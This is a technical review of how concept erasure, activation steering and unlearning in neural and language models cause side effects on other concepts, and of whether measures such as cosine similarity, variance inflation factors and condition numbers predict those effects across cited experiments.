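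Language models allow erasure to be tested without refitting the readout. Holsteg and colleagues used prompts about people in various occupations and measured the odds that a Llama model from Meta continued with "he" rather than "she". Each occupation has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The researchers erased the stereotype score from the last layer, then estimated how much a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he". For the stereotype score, the multiplier fell from 3.6–4.0 to 0.8–0.9, where 1 means no effect. The table shows the multipliers for the factual score, whose effect the erasure was meant to preserve.

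| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SAL again did more damage than LEACE. SPLICE had the highest multipliers, but it overshot in both Llama 2 models, where LEACE stayed closer to the original.

The overshoot follows from testing on balanced data. The researchers chose test prompts in which the two scores were uncorrelated. Let a and b be the logarithms of the original multipliers for the factual and stereotype scores, and r the correlation between the scores in the data used to fit the eraser. If linear probes can read both scores perfectly and the scores have equal variance, LEACE leaves a unchanged on the balanced prompts, while SPLICE changes it to

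(a + br) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, SPLICE's multiplier would be 23 for Llama 2 7B and 30 for the 13B model, close to the measured 24 and 33. For Llama 3 it would be 29, more than twice the measured value. Llama 3's multiplier after LEACE was also much lower than predicted, so at least one of the assumptions fails for that model.

Erasing from several layers made the results erratic. For Llama 2 7B, SPLICE gave a factual multiplier of 37.9 when the researchers edited the last three layers, 15.1 for the last five and 78.2 for the last nine. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the covariances of a single layer.

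They also tested SPLICE on Winobias, a set of sentences that each mention two professions and a pronoun. The model has to name the profession that the pronoun refers to. The researchers erased information about whether a sentence matched gender stereotypes and protected the covariance with all 40 professions. SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did in two of three Llama models, especially on sentences that contradict the stereotype. Its performance then declined as they edited more layers, which they suspect was because they protected so many professions.

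The VIF offers a reason for this suspicion. With several protected concepts, SPLICE moves the representations further than LEACE by a factor equal to the target's VIF in a table that includes all of them. Adding a profession to the table can only raise that VIF. An engineer could compute the VIF beforehand and protect fewer concepts if it is too high.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) scored edits of BERT's representations on how fully they changed a target concept and how little they changed another. The target was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject, and the other concept was the number of a different noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

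They trained separate validation probes for the two concepts on data in which the concepts were independent, then applied the probes to the edited representations without refitting. Completeness measures how close the target concept's probe comes to the intended result. For an erasure, the intended result is a probability of 50% for each value, so completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probe's probability for "singular". Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the other probe's probabilities, scaled so that the largest possible change gives a selectivity of zero.

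The team compared erasure with counterfactual edits, which try to turn singulars into plurals or the reverse. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at the strength that best balanced the two scores.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 |
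| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 0.83. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is partly because every English subject has a grammatical number, so the probe has never seen a representation without one. The results in the table come from nonlinear probes. Linear probes gave the two erasure methods higher completeness and lower selectivity, so using them would have shown more erasure and more damage.

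The counts of singular and plural nouns in the test data imply a correlation of about 0.17 between the two concepts. Squaring this correlation would give a predicted signal loss of 3%. That figure is not comparable with a selectivity of 0.78, because the formula predicts how much information is left, whereas selectivity includes every shift in a frozen probe's output, even shifts that refitting could undo.

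In the table, selectivity for the same two concepts ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 across methods. The nonlinear counterfactual edits balanced completeness and selectivity best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did so in layers 10 to 12. Linear diagnostics may therefore describe the last layers better than the middle ones.

### Forty attributes with strongly and weakly correlated controls

*MANCE* comes closer to testing forecasts, because it chose the kept concepts by their correlation with the target. It used CLIP's representations of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". It erased each attribute in turn and measured the average accuracy of probes for five control attributes. One set of tests used the five attributes most correlated with the target, and another used the five least correlated.

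The table gives the number of attributes, out of 40, for which LEACE stayed within a given loss of control accuracy.

| Largest loss allowed | Least correlated controls | Most correlated controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 39 | 20 |
| 3 points | 40 | 37 |
| 5 points | 40 | 40 |

The correlation between labels worked well as a rough predictor of side effects. Weakly correlated controls almost always stayed within the one-point limit, while strongly correlated ones exceeded it half the time.

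Among strongly correlated controls, the average correlation barely predicted whether LEACE would exceed the one-point limit. For the first 32 attributes in the paper's alphabetical list, the controls had an average absolute correlation with the target of 0.31 when LEACE exceeded the limit and 0.28 when it did not. In a random pair of one attribute that exceeded the limit and one that did not, the first would have the higher average only 57% of the time. "Male" stayed within the limit although its correlation with lipstick is 0.80, while "blurry" exceeded the limit with no correlation above 0.18.

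Noise is one likely reason. There were 300 test photographs, so a loss of one point means 15 more wrong answers out of 1,500. Accuracy also reveals little about rare attributes such as goatees, since a probe that always predicts "no" is nearly always right. Computing the tolerance from the CLIP representations would show whether it ranks the attributes better than the labels do.

LEACE also left most of the information about some targets in place. After it erased "male", a new nonlinear probe was still 37.3 points more accurate than always guessing the more common value. With that much information left, there was little reason to expect the erasure to harm controls correlated with being male.

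### Erasing nonlinear information

MANCE is meant to remove the information about the target concept that LEACE leaves behind. It trains a nonlinear probe for the target and finds the change to each representation that would most affect the probe's output. It then keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. The researchers reason that natural representations lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, and that moving them off it damages other concepts. Each step moves a representation at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours, and the procedure takes 60 steps, with a new probe every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

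*MANCE* covers 119 settings, 80 with face photographs and 39 with text. The text settings combine 13 language models with three targets: gender, sycophancy and safety. The kept concepts were profession, answer preference and helpfulness. For the text settings, the table shows how much more accurate than the majority guess a new nonlinear probe for the target still was after erasure, when the kept concept could lose at most three points of accuracy.

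| Method | Average accuracy above the majority guess | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 points | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 9.8 points | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 37 |

For the iterative methods, the researchers picked the best step on the test data, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The gap between MANCE++ and the version without the constraint is still large, which suggests that an edit can do damage by moving representations to regions where natural ones never occur, even if the concepts hardly overlap.

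After LEACE, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the majority class. MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to 53.9%. The researchers allowed profession accuracy to fall by up to five points. Averaged over the 13 models, it rose by 0.2 points under LEACE and fell by 1.4 points under MANCE++.

The tolerance formula can't predict this difference because it uses one covariance matrix for all the data and one direction for the target. Its forecast is the same whether or not the edit also removes nonlinear information. MANCE moves each representation in its own direction, so a comparable diagnostic would have to measure the overlap between the concepts around each point.

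A simple calculation gives the unavoidable cost of complete erasure for two-valued concepts. Suppose that the target and the kept concept each apply to half the photographs and have a correlation of 0.8. The kept concept then applies to 90% of the photographs with the target and 10% of those without it. After complete erasure, a classifier has to answer "yes" equally often in both groups, so it can be right at most 60% of the time. In general, the limit for two such balanced concepts with correlation r is

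1 − |r|/2

At a correlation of 0.3 the limit is 85%, which doesn't reduce accuracy if the classifier was already no more accurate than that. LEACE isn't subject to this limit, because a classifier's answers can still differ between the groups when their average representations are equal.

The results on face photographs fit this prediction. With weakly correlated controls, MANCE++ erased "male" completely and lowered the average accuracy on the controls by less than one point. With strongly correlated controls and a five-point limit on that drop, its best attempt left "male" as readable as LEACE had. If the accuracy for lipstick alone fell from 90% to 60%, the average over the five controls would drop by six points, which exceeds the limit.

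Four other attributes have a correlation of at least 0.69 with one of their controls: heavy makeup, lipstick, smiling and high cheekbones. For smiling and high cheekbones, no step of MANCE++ stayed within the five-point limit. After the best permitted step, a nonlinear probe still scored 13.0 points above the majority guess for makeup and 28.7 points above it for lipstick. Among the remaining 35 attributes, the probe stayed more than one point above the majority guess only for "attractive", at 15.3 points. The highest correlation between "attractive" and one of its controls is 0.51.

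The largest correlation between labels thus separated the successes from the failures almost perfectly, although the average correlation had hardly predicted LEACE's side effects. This comparison is retrospective and needs confirmation on other attributes. It suggests that label correlations are better at predicting the side effects of complete erasure than those of making a concept linearly unreadable.

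## Steering experiments that test similarity and condition numbers as forecasts

Researchers have tested forecasts of side effects more directly for language model steering than for concept erasure. Both methods raise the question of whether the overlap between two directions predicts how an edit along one affects the other, although steering doesn't remove information as erasure does. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of measured side effects with forecasts that required no steering.

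### The cross-effect matrix

The experiments covered 67 chatbot behaviours, such as being thorough, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. The steering direction for each behaviour was the average difference in activations across about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 directions, respectively.

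To fill one row of the matrix, they steered one of these behaviours at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests to bug reports and angry complaints. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry is the average slope of one behaviour's score against the steering strength. One entry, for example, measures how steering towards thoroughness changes how readily the model admits uncertainty. A full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

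Steering had a statistically significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths that left the text coherent. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at a much higher strength.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the matrix's variance. Many directions make answers either terser or more elaborate, with more examples and unrequested advice. When the judge scored unsteered answers, the leading pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the 67 behaviours are not just different names for the same thing.

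The results depend on the judge's scores, which human ratings support only in part. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing those scores. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours met the researchers' standard of 0.70.

### Cosine similarity as a forecast

If similar directions have similar effects, steering along one should mostly shift behaviours whose own directions have a high cosine with it. To test this, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line from cosine to effect using the remaining behaviours, and used it to predict the effects that involved the missing one. They also tried whitening the directions first. If a steering direction is a concept's pattern, the whitened cosine is the correlation r in the tolerance formula, so the experiment also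 tests that formula's main input.

| Share of held-out variance explained | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Whitened cosine | 21% | 23% | 17% |
| Whitened cosine, shared component removed | under 1% | 3% | 3% |

Whitening helped a lot on the Gemma models, as the algebra suggests, but not on Qwen. Even the best result was only 23%, and the last row shows that nearly all of it depended on one component that the steering directions share. The whitened cosine may therefore have measured how much of this shared component each direction contains rather than the overlap between particular pairs.

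The forecasts also depended on steering every behaviour at the same layer. In a smaller experiment with 26 behaviours, each steered at its own layer, none of the similarity measures predicted anything, even after the researchers translated all the directions to a common layer.

Some developers treat a low cosine between a steering direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests as a sign of safety. In the three models, this cosine had correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 with the measured effect on refusal. None differs reliably from zero, but the confidence intervals exclude positive correlations above 0.19, so the check is close to useless for these models.

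Overlap between directions sometimes predicts a side effect. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, a trait whose direction is positively correlated with that of nervousness. Carelessness rose 18% as much as nervousness did. This is only one pair of traits, so it can't show how often such predictions succeed.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how far apart the positive and negative examples of a behaviour were, and tested whether this distance predicted how well steering produced that behaviour. The correlation over 50 behaviours was −0.045. Ong and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that similarity is a poor predictor, but the result concerns intended effects and has little bearing on side effects.

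### Opposite effects in the two directions

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves when the researchers repeatedly split the prompts at random.

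A symmetric measure gives the same value whichever behaviour comes first. The cosine between thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure is one number, so a forecast based on it must predict the same sign for the effect of each on the other, and one of those predictions will be wrong. This also applies to whitened cosines, correlations between labels and any other symmetric measure.

If a quarter of the pairs have opposite signs, an ideal symmetric measure would still get seven eighths of the signs right. Asymmetry also limits how well such a measure can predict the size of the effects. The matrix splits into a symmetric part, which averages the two effects in each pair, and an antisymmetric part, which contains half their difference. The antisymmetric part holds 35% to 41% of the total squared effects, so a symmetric measure could explain at most about 60% to 65% of the variance. The best cosine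 explained 23%, so asymmetry can't be the main reason for its failure.

The VIF of two predictors is also symmetric, so the same argument applies to it. Because it has no sign, it cannot predict whether steering will raise or lower a behaviour. It could at most predict the size of the change, and would have to predict the same size whichever of the two is steered.

The missing sign matters less for erasure, because deleting a direction can't increase the R² of a refitted linear readout on the data used to fit it. Only the size of the loss needs to be predicted. That loss can still depend on which of the two concepts is erased, and the tolerance formula accounts for this by multiplying r² by the kept concept's original R². For example, if "nurse" has an R² of 0.6, gender has 0.9, and r is 0.5, erasing gender would lower the R² for "nurse" by 0.15, while erasing "nurse" would lower the R² for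 gender by 0.225. When several concepts are erased together, the relevant VIF comes from regressing the kept concept on all of them, so it is not a symmetric comparison of a pair.

A single linear layer could not produce opposite signs. If steering adds the pattern cᵢ of one behaviour, the output of a least-squares probe for another behaviour with pattern cⱼ shifts in proportion to cⱼᵀΣ⁻¹cᵢ. This quantity stays the same when i and j are exchanged, so the opposite signs must come from something else, such as the processing in later layers or differences between the prompts that define a direction and the text in which the behaviour appears.

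### Propagating a direction through the network

Ong and colleagues propose a forecaster that avoids this symmetry by representing the steered and affected behaviours differently. It has two parts, both fitted to 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. A set of linear probes, rⱼ, predicts the judge's score for each behaviour from activations four or five layers after the steered layer. A linear map, W, predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer.

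If steering adds the direction vᵢ, the later activations should change by about Wvᵢ. The predicted effect on behaviour j is then the inner product

(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

For the reverse effect, the prediction is (Wvⱼ) · rᵢ, which can have a different size and sign.

The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of steering a behaviour the researchers had left out. It covers only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours that the probes could read reliably.

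| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probes with the map W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map improved the forecast for all three models, but the correlations are still far below the limit. Across all 67 behaviours, they fall to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27.

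Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the actual change in activations, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, not much better overall than the forecast. When they refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other behaviours, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the activations contained useful information that probes trained on ordinary text had missed. The tolerance formula uses probes of the same kind, so it may have the same weakness when used to predict a model's behaviour rather than just what a new probe can detect.

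The forecaster was better at predicting the sign of large effects. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, raw cosine got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth. These differences are within the margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that the forecaster predicts signs better than raw cosine, although it clearly ranks effects better.

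### How much the affected behaviour matters

The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected. In the three models, the affected behaviour alone explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 8%, 15% and 5%. This supports using average fragility as a baseline for erasure forecasts.

Fragility was also a better predictor of the largest effects than the forecaster. For each steered behaviour, the researchers took the five behaviours that had changed most on average when other behaviours were steered. Between 42% and 54% of the effects on these five were among the largest tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the five that the forecaster ranked highest.

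Which behaviour was steered and which was affected together explained about half of the variance in the size of the side effects. The other half includes measurement noise and effects specific to particular pairs of behaviours. A pairwise overlap measure can improve the prediction only by accounting for these pair-specific effects.

Similarity worked better for predicting the total side effects of a direction. A score that combined the direction's raw similarities to the others had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34 with this total. A VIF from a full table of concepts would be a similar overall score. But the measured correlations may be too high, because the researchers had steered the more disruptive directions less strongly. Adjusting for steering strength reduced the correlations for a similar score, the length of Wvᵢ, from 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56.

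Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose another measure of total damage. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, both scaled to length one, they define the damage as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This is less impressive than it sounds if the comparison includes different steering strengths, since stronger steering tends to increase the measure and reduce accuracy anyway. The measure also weights changes in the opposite way to the tolerance formula, which uses Σ⁻¹. A change along a low-variance direction adds little to this damage score, but could greatly alter the output of a probe that reads a concept there.

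### The condition number as a leakage forecast

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested the Gram matrix and its condition number in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered answers to climate change questions towards one of four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations.

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the four steering directions, each of length one, so that the Gram matrix G = DᵀD contains their cosines. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, adding one also moves the activation 0.7 as far along the other. The researchers call this leakage and propose the condition number of G as a measure of how severe it will be.

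A language model judged whether a steered or an unsteered answer to the same question put more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the intended value, and spillover is how often it won on the other three. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means no change on average. The net steering effect is the target effect minus the spillover.

The directions came from four methods. Probe directions are the weights of linear classifiers. Contrast directions are average differences between activations with and without an instruction to adopt a persona that holds the value. ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts, and RepE takes the main axis of variation among many pairs. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B with 200 questions. The expected spillover is this report's own calculation from the published cosines, and it assumes that emphasis on a value rises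 in proportion to movement along its direction.

| Directions | Condition number | Average cosine | Target effect | Expected spillover | Measured spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.9 | 0.06 | 55.5% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| RepE | 7.8 | −0.04 | 53.3% | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| ActAdd | 14.2 | 0.51 | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| Contrast | 24.4 | 0.69 | 55.2% | 53.6% | 49.4% |

The condition number did not predict the spillover, which was nearly the same for all four sets and slightly higher for the set with the lowest condition number. Each spillover figure is based on 2,400 comparisons, so sampling error probably doesn't explain why the contrast directions fell four points short of the expected value.

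The individual cosines predicted spillover no better. Across the 16 combinations of direction type and steered value, the average cosine with the other three values has a correlation of −0.11 with the measured spillover. The condition number can also mislead because it does not distinguish between increasing the emphasis on other values and reducing it. The RepE directions have cosines ranging from −0.66 to 0.58, so steering with them should increase the emphasis on some values and reduce it on others.

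The study's other experiments also show no consistent relationship between the condition number and the net steering effect:

| Values steered | Condition number | Net effect, uncorrected | Net effect, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in medical ethics | 5.3 | 2.5% | 14.2% |
| 4 in climate | 24.4 | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| 8 in climate | 157.6 | −3.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 in climate | 208.7 | −3.4% | 6.7% |
| 12 in climate | 329.7 | 6.0% | 17.8% |

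Uncorrected steering had its highest net effect at the highest condition number. This comparison is rough because the values differ between rows and all but the four climate values were tested on only 50 questions.

A better test is to vary the steering strength while keeping the directions fixed. The Gram matrix then stays the same, so Pan and colleagues argue that the target effect and the spillover should grow in proportion. On a sample of 20 questions, tripling the strength of uncorrected contrast steering raised the target effect from 62.5% to 74.4%, but spillover went from 63.1% to 62.7%. The sample is small, but it does not show the predicted increase in spillover.

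### The inverse-Gram correction

The Gram matrix was more successful as a way of correcting the steering. Let w list how far the activation should move along each direction. Ordinary steering adds Dw, but the corrected version adds DG⁻¹w. The movement along the directions is then

DᵀDG⁻¹w = GG⁻¹w = w

so each direction gets exactly the requested amount.

For a single value, this correction is equivalent to regressing the value's direction on the other directions and multiplying the part they do not explain by the direction's VIF. The published cosines give a VIF of about 4.7 for the social justice contrast direction, so the other three directions explain 79% of its squared length. Unlike the usual VIF for predictors, this one is calculated without subtracting means. The Ortho erasure of Canizales and colleagues uses the Gram matrix in a similar way to protect listed concepts.

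The correction raised the net steering effect from 5.9% to 14.0% with the contrast directions. It also roughly doubled the effect for RepE and ActAdd, and improved steering on two larger models. It made little difference for the probe directions, which were already almost orthogonal.

The gain did not depend on the condition number in any simple way. It was 11.7 points for medical ethics, where the condition number was only 5.3, and 8.1 points for the four climate values. When Pan and colleagues repeated the climate experiment at three network layers, the gain was smallest where the condition number was highest.

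It is also unclear whether the correction works by stopping leakage. Of the 8.1 points gained with the contrast directions, 6.5 came from a drop in spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. Spillover should have stayed near 50% if the correction only prevented movement along the other directions, but the corrected answers put less emphasis on the other values than unsteered answers did.

Human judgments of 240 of the comparisons differed from the model's scores. For the intended value, people preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, they preferred it 14% and 12% of the time, respectively. Ties count as no preference for the steered answer, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the model's scores. Still, they suggest that the correction strengthens the effect on the intended value, and they give no evidence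 that it reduces spillover to the others.

Separating directions can also make steering worse. When Pan and colleagues steered towards both social justice and the interests of future generations, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87, the correction reduced the net effect from 15.5% to 3.5%. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making personality directions orthogonal reduced their dependence but made steering much less effective. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that orthogonal directions helped when steering several traits at once, although some interference remained.

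### From adding a direction to removing one

In a linear layer, the side effects of adding a direction and of removing it depend on the same inner product. Let a be the weights of a least-squares readout for "nurse", ŷ its output, and c the pattern of gender. Steering adds αc to every biography, which shifts the readout's output by α(a·c). LEACE subtracts c·ẑ/Var(ẑ), which removes a share of the output's variance equal to

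(a·c)² / [Var(ŷ) · Var(ẑ)]

This is the r² in the tolerance formula, so squaring the shift from steering, measured in standard deviations of ŷ, gives a number proportional to the share of linear signal that erasure would remove. We could therefore use a table of steering effects to rank the expected losses from erasing the same direction. Neither Ong and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested this, and the ranking may not hold for behaviour that depends on nonlinear processing in later layers.

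The signs and average effects measured in steering experiments do not carry over to erasure. Steering shifts every input equally, but erasure shifts inputs by different amounts and moves those with high and low ẑ in opposite directions. The average output can stay the same even if erasure removes all the information about a kept concept, so the damage might not show in a behaviour's average score.

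On Gemma-2-2B, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weak steering along some directions improved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that reversing the direction eliminated the improvements or turned them into losses. Neither result predicts how deleting the direction would affect accuracy, because deletion moves some inputs one way along it and others the opposite way.

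Deleting a direction can also change the activation much more than steering does. *ORBIT* (2026) describes adding a direction as approximately a small rotation of the activation, and directional ablation as rotating the activation until it is at right angles to the direction. Ong and colleagues limited the steering strength to keep the text coherent, and within those limits the effects were close to linear. Ablation has no adjustable strength, so it may take the activations outside the range where the same slopes apply.

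The inverse-Gram correction would leave an erasure incomplete, because erasure has to remove both the part of a direction that is unique to one value and the part it shares with the others. Steering can use the unique part alone. The corrected direction for social justice is orthogonal to the other three values' directions, so deleting it with an orthogonal projection would leave them intact. But it would remove only 1/VIF, or 21%, of the squared length of the original social-justice direction. Fel and colleagues showed that an edit of this kind removes all covariance with a concept only if it subtracts along the concept's own pattern.

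## Unlearning experiments that measure entanglement before the damage

The tolerance formula measures how much a single direction overlaps with other concepts, but unlearning changes a model's weights and doesn't delete a single direction. Researchers who study its side effects use the term entanglement for how much structure the knowledge to be removed shares with the knowledge to be kept. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that makes language models forget facts about invented authors, described the effect early on. When a Llama 2 model unlearned some of these authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, and its answers about real authors worsened less. Later studies measured the overlap first and then checked whether it predicted the damage.

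### Measures of entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score that compares the spread within the forget and retain sets with the distance between them:

ES = (V_R + V_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

V_R and V_F are the average squared distances of the retained and forgotten examples from their own set means, μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the mean of all the examples. A high score means that the two sets form overlapping clouds. If the sets are equally large, the variance between the sets is a fraction 2/(2 + ES) of the total variance.

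The score is infinite when the two sets have the same mean, as they do after LEACE erases the label that separates them. It therefore measures how hard it is to tell from a representation which set an example belongs to, whereas tolerance measures how much two concepts overlap across the same examples. The score also ignores the shape of the distributions. Suppose two sets are 2 units apart on one axis, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 on that axis and 10 on another. A linear probe could separate them perfectly, but the score is 200 because the second axis dominates the variance.

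To test the entanglement score, Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images at different distances from the centre of a classifier's embedding space. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method did worse on the most entangled sets than on the least entangled. Performance fell most for methods that train the classifier on wrong labels, presumably because a retained image close to a forgotten one picks up the same wrong label.

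These forget sets contained different images, so they may have differed in more than their entanglement. Sondej and Yang (2025) varied the algorithm instead in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Before computing the unlearning updates, they removed the directions that many texts share, and they report that general performance declined less. This evidence is also indirect, because a new algorithm can help for other reasons.

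### Six models with different degrees of separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects more in each successive model. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text.

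Their training method was selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) from a technique called *Gradient Routing* (2024). SGTM reserves a small part of the network for one subject, in this case 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer.

| Training text | Change to ordinary training | Parameters that learn from it |
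|---|---|---|
| Biology | Discard all updates outside the reserved part | Reserved part only |
| A random 10% of other text | Switch the reserved part off | Everything else |
| The remaining 90% | None | All |

Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part after training to remove the subject. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they wanted only the separation that the training produces. One model was trained without SGTM, and the other five were trained with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps.

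To check the separation, they took the final-layer activations of 1,024 test passages for each pair of domains and averaged the activations over each passage. They then computed Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of two clouds of points after a nonlinear transformation, so it also detects differences in shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random directions (512 here) and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

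Biology separated from other subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change happened between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two groups of three. As a control, the researchers compared general text with medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology. Those subjects separated from general text too, but only a quarter to a third as much.

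They then made every model unlearn biology with three algorithms. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the model's loss on biology text and lowers it on retained text. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the activations for biology text towards random directions and holds those for retained text in place. The table compares the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

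| Algorithm | Damage to general text, most entangled model relative to the separated ones | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times | Same order of models, but standard errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The WGA result is the clearest, since the models fell into the same two groups by damage as by entanglement. For WDR, the standard errors overlap on general text as well. RMU did so little damage to any of the models that its ratio is between very small numbers, and the model with 20% SGTM did as well as the separated group.

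### What the design shows about cause

The researchers used the same forget sets and algorithms on all six models, so differences between those can't explain the results. They also set the degree of separation themselves, before any damage occurred. The results are therefore much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that a model's structure affects how much collateral damage unlearning causes.

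Something other than entanglement may still explain the result, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM to concentrate a subject in a few parameters. Gradient ascent on biology text may mostly change those parameters and leave the rest largely unchanged, even if the activations for biology and other text overlap as much as before. Repeating the unlearning with those few parameters frozen would help distinguish the two explanations, because gradient ascent would then have to change the other parameters.

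The models may also differ in quality. Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM reduced performance on general text about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. Wybitul and colleagues measured changes from each model's own starting point, which removes differences in initial loss. But a rise of 0.4 might be easier to produce in a model that had learned biology less thoroughly.

Each level of SGTM has only one trained model, since the five repetitions varied only the unlearning. The models fall into two groups, so the data can't show whether damage rises smoothly with entanglement. The measures also describe the final layer, whereas RMU edits layers 5 to 7 of 16.

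The experiment suggests that an engineer choosing between models should expect less damage in the one that separates the forget set better. It doesn't predict which subjects will be damaged within that model. Wybitul and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their measures aren't comparable between pairs of subjects, so comparing these values wouldn't show whether medicine or history is more entangled with biology.

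### A predictor built from the texts

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, compared many forget sets within the same model. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built ten forget sets of 50 passages for each topic, 100 sets in all. They unlearned every set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text as an answer the model should avoid, and its updates shrink as the text becomes less likely. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten.

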